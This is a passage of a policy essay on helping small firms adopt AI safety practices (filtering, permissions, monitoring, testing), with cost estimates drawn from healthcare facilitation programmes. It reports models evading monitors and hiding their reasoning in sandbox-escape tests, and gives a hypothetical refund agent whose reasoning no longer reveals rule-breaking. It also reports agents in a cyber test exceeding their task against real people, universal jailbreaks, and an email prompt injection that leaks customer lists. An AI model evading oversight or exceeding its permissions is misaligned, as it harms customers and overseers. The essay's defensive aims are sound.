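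How fast a practice spreads depends partly on whether people can see it work. *Planned Behavior Change*, a guide from the University of Florida's extension service (UF/IFAS), lists this among five characteristics identified by Everett Rogers, who studied how new ideas spread. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add that "preventive innovations" bring a delayed reward or none that anyone can see. Farmers can see that their maize is taller, but doctors can't see the heart attacks that daily aspirin prevented, so medicine is a better guide to AI than farming is. Facilitators in medicine counted how many patients received the right drug instead, and an AI company can count how many test calls its product handles correctly.

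The comparison with farming is weakest on who bears the harm. A farmer who plants badly mostly loses his own crop. A clinic's mistakes harm its patients, but the staff at least meet them. If an AI model helps someone make a poison, the victims may never have been customers of any company involved. The more distant the victims are from the firm, the less advice alone will achieve, and the stronger the case for a built-in safeguard or a legal duty.

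Farmers who sell into a large market hardly compete with their neighbours, because one farmer's good harvest doesn't change the price. AI start-ups often compete with each other, and the business owners studied by Cai and Szeidl shared less with competitors when the information was commercially useful. Deployers, such as clinics in different towns, are more like the farmers.

### When a practice stops working

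A practice can gradually lose its effect even when a firm follows it faithfully. Monitoring is the clearest current example. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions (such as which files it opens), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), or both.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers had expected. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked. It also reports that when testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes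 (sealed-off test environments), the models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles refunds and a second model that monitors the agent's reasoning. In March the agent writes that a customer has missed the 30-day limit but that a refund will end the complaint, and the monitor flags it. In September the supplier replaces the agent's model. The new model makes the same kind of refund without mentioning the limit in its reasoning, so the monitor does not flag it. The shop's dashboard now shows fewer warnings and looks better than it did in March.

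The shop could discover this by testing the monitor every month. Someone could send the agent requests that break the refund rules and count how many of the improper refunds the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 18 of 20 before the new model arrived and catches 9 of 20 afterwards, the shop knows it needs another check.

Monitoring is still worth doing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and published research, concludes that existing methods largely work on today's systems. It also describes more than twenty ways those methods could get worse, and the experts disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions will be enough to prevent harm. Small firms should probably learn the kinds of monitoring that don't depend on a model's reasoning, such as adding up the day's refunds or phoning a few callers who hung up. Suppliers are better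 placed to do the rest, since they can adjust the monitor whenever they change the model.

The decline also matters for laws and certificates. If the rules require "a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning", a firm could keep passing audits for years after the reasoning stopped revealing anything.

### Five practices and a channel for each

The choices below are judgements, since no trial has compared channels for any of these practices.

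| Practice | Reasons | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous requests | Improving but beatable; goes out of date within months; the firm can't see it work; strangers bear much of the harm; firms have no need to learn it from rivals | Inherited safeguards |
| Limiting an agent's permissions | Effective by simple logic; lasts for years; easy to check; protects the firm's own data too; reveals little to rivals | A small collaborative with a coach |
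| Testing a product in its own setting | Finds real faults, though its effect on harm is unknown; the method lasts but the cases need updating; failures are visible once someone looks; customers bear the harm; rivals hide failures | An adviser |
| Monitoring and incident response | Partly losing force; needs frequent changes; missed incidents are invisible; customers bear most of the harm; rivals hide incidents | Pressure from customers, and from the law for serious harm |
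| Dangerous-capability tests, for firms that train or heavily modify models | Methods still developing; tests change with the models; only specialists can read the results; strangers bear the harm; details are risky to share even with friendly peers | A specialist adviser who runs the test |

Filters have to change as fast as the attacks on them, so they belong with the supplier. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's red-teamers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. Small firms could not have made that improvement themselves, but any that switched to the newer models benefited from it.

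However, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. Even if a jailbreak takes 10 minutes on one model and 400 on another, an expert can still succeed within a working day, and the same jailbreak may then work on thousands of products. Builders should assume that the filter will sometimes fail and limit what the model can access.

Limiting permissions suits a collaborative, because collaboratives have done best with straightforward changes that each team controls. A supplier can't know which records a vet's booking agent needs, but firms with similar products have similar problems and can copy each other's solutions. However, a busy founder may not have the time, and platforms could do much of the work for free by giving new agents no access until someone grants it. A programme should therefore ask the largest platforms to change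 their defaults before it recruits any firms. The collaborative could then spend its time on agents that need broad access.

A firm testing a product in the setting where it will be used needs help writing the test cases and judging the odd answers. An adviser can do both, but good advisers may be hard to find. *Effective Facilitator Strategies for Supporting Primary Care Practice Change* classed 33 of EvidenceNOW's 116 facilitators with at least four clinics as more effective and 30 as less effective. Clinics with a more effective facilitator improved by 3.6 percentage points more on average, though this partly follows from how the researchers defined the groups.

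The differences between regions are more worrying. In one region, 12 of 18 facilitators were more effective and two were less effective. In another, none of the 12 was more effective and 11 were less effective. Some regions may have had easier clinics, but the organisation behind the facilitators probably matters too. *Dedicated Workforce Required to Support Large-Scale Practice Improvement* concludes that a large group of facilitators needs initial training, continuing support and monitoring.

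Firms need outside pressure to monitor their systems and respond to incidents because they gain little from finding incidents that nobody else has noticed. A clinic's contract could require the builder to keep logs, name someone who can stop the system at any hour, and report serious failures within a day. A single clinic can't negotiate this, but a regional health body could write the clause for all its clinics.

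Pressure could easily backfire here, because a builder that loses a client whenever it reports an incident will learn to look less carefully for incidents. The contract should penalise late or missing reports much more heavily than honest ones. It should also let the builder choose its monitoring method, provided the builder shows every few months that the method still catches planted faults.

Small firms shouldn't run the most dangerous tests themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed their design. A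 five-person company with a downloaded test kit is unlikely to be more careful than the institute was.

Such a company may be working with a very capable model. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

But there are few specialist testers, and a start-up that has to wait three months for one may release its model without testing. Testers could save time by first sorting firms by their training data. Fine-tuning a model on dental appointment notes won't teach it to hack, but it may weaken the model's refusals. The firm can check for that in an afternoon by asking the model the same standard questions before and after fine-tuning. A firm that trains a model on hacking exercises or virology papers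 should go to the front of the queue. But if the original weights are public and anyone could make the same change for a few hundred dollars, the test can protect only the firm's own customers.

### What it would cost to help 10,000 firms

A government programme to help 10,000 small firms with AI safety would need about 1,000 advisers if it used the same ratio as EvidenceNOW, which had 162 facilitators for 1,630 clinics, or about one for every ten. Based on costs from NIATx 200, the trial in addiction clinics, coaching would cost about $29 million ($2,878 per firm), and the full package of coaching, calls and meetings would cost about $79 million ($7,930 per firm).

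The estimates of 1,000 advisers and $29 million are inconsistent, because each adviser would get $29,000, which wouldn't pay a full-time salary. NIATx coaches mostly worked remotely, while many EvidenceNOW facilitators had small caseloads, and 20 worked with only one clinic. Hours are a better guide to staffing. At EvidenceNOW's average of 18.1 hours per clinic, 10,000 firms would need 181,000 hours. If a full-time adviser spends 600 hours a year with firms and the rest on travel, preparation and training, about 300 advisers could do the work in a year.

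The $29 million figure is also too low today. American prices have risen by roughly half since the trial, so coaching would now cost about $43 million. A coach who can read transcripts, understand an agent's permissions and talk to founders could easily cost twice as much as a clinic coach, so $86 million is more realistic.

*Cost Estimates for Operating a Primary Care Practice Facilitation Program* points to a similar amount. It puts the median cost at $9,670 per clinic for at least six visits, excluding administration, which would come to about $97 million for 10,000 firms. About half went on assessing the clinic and getting started, so a programme would lose much of its investment in any firm that dropped out after the second visit.

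Health programmes can sometimes earn back what they spend. *Costs and economic evaluations of Quality Improvement Collaboratives in healthcare* (de la Perrelle, Radisic and colleagues, 2020) found only eight studies that met its criteria. Five favoured the collaborative, two were unclear and one was unfavourable, though studies with bad results may have gone unpublished. Much of the benefit came from cheaper care. In one Dutch programme, better diabetes care cost about $19 per patient over two years and reduced later complications. It would be harder for an AI programme to recover its money. If an AI receptionist stops failing to recognise heart attacks, patients gain a great deal, but the agency that paid for the adviser gets nothing back.

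But most of the 10,000 firms wouldn't need a visit. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the harm an agent could do grows with its access and the stakes of its work, which is a sensible basis for sorting firms. The numbers below are invented, except for the coaching cost of about $8,600 per firm, which comes from the $86 million estimate.

| What the firm does | Firms | Help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
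| Uses ready-made AI to draft or summarise, and an employee checks the result | 7,000 | Inherited safeguards and a one-page guide | Very little |
| Uses a product that talks to customers or acts for them | 2,000 | A one-hour call about settings, at $250 | $0.5 million |
| Builds such a product, or sets up an agent that could do serious damage | 950 | Coaching | $8.2 million |
| Trains or heavily modifies a model | 50 | Coaching, and a specialist test at $50,000 | $2.9 million |

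The total is $11.6 million instead of $86 million, and about 34 full-time advisers could do the coaching and the calls. A one-hour call is enough for a clinic with an AI receptionist only if an adviser is also working with the company that built the receptionist. If that company is abroad or refuses help, the clinic needs more than an hour.

Some firms will also put themselves in the wrong group because they don't know what AI their staff are using. If 5% of the 7,000 firms in the low-risk group have an agent that could do serious damage, 350 firms would miss out on coaching, which is more than a third of the number the programme does coach. The organisers could phone 200 low-risk firms at random and ask what their AI can open, send and delete. If ten of them are in the wrong group, the form needs better questions.

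### What to keep out of the lessons

Teaching people about a weakness can also teach them how to exploit it. Suppose an adviser finds that a sentence hidden in an email makes an AI booking agent send its customer list to a stranger. Twenty other builders may have the same problem. If the adviser sends them the exact sentence, they can test their own agents that afternoon, but anyone else who gets the message can use it in an attack.

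The risk of a leak grows quickly as more people know the sentence. If each of the 20 builders tells three people, and each of those people has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one of the 60 does so is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. With five people, it is about 5%. The adviser should therefore give the sentence only to the affected builder and the model's supplier at first, since they can act on it.

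The other builders can learn the defence without seeing the attack. The adviser can explain that an email may contain hidden instructions and that an agent shouldn't send files to a new address without a person's approval. The builders can test their own agents by sending them an email that asks for the word "pineapple" in the reply. If "pineapple" appears, the agent follows instructions from strangers. If it doesn't, an attacker may still find wording that works, so the builder should restrict the agent either way.

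Dangerous-capability tests need stricter limits on what is shared. A small firm needs to know whether its model passed and what to do if it failed, but it doesn't need a transcript of the model partly planning an attack. The test questions should stay private too. A company can still copy AISI's tighter internet controls and live monitoring without knowing how the agents targeted anyone.

Builders can't fix a fault that is kept secret from them, and attackers may still find it themselves. AI probably helps attackers find it sooner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

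A programme that withholds a software fault should set a date for publishing it, perhaps 30 days after a fix or 90 days after the discovery, whichever comes first. The deadline gives a builder who ignored the adviser's first message a reason to answer the second. But the programme's teaching materials should never include details that would help someone make a biological weapon, because no software update will make those details safe to publish.
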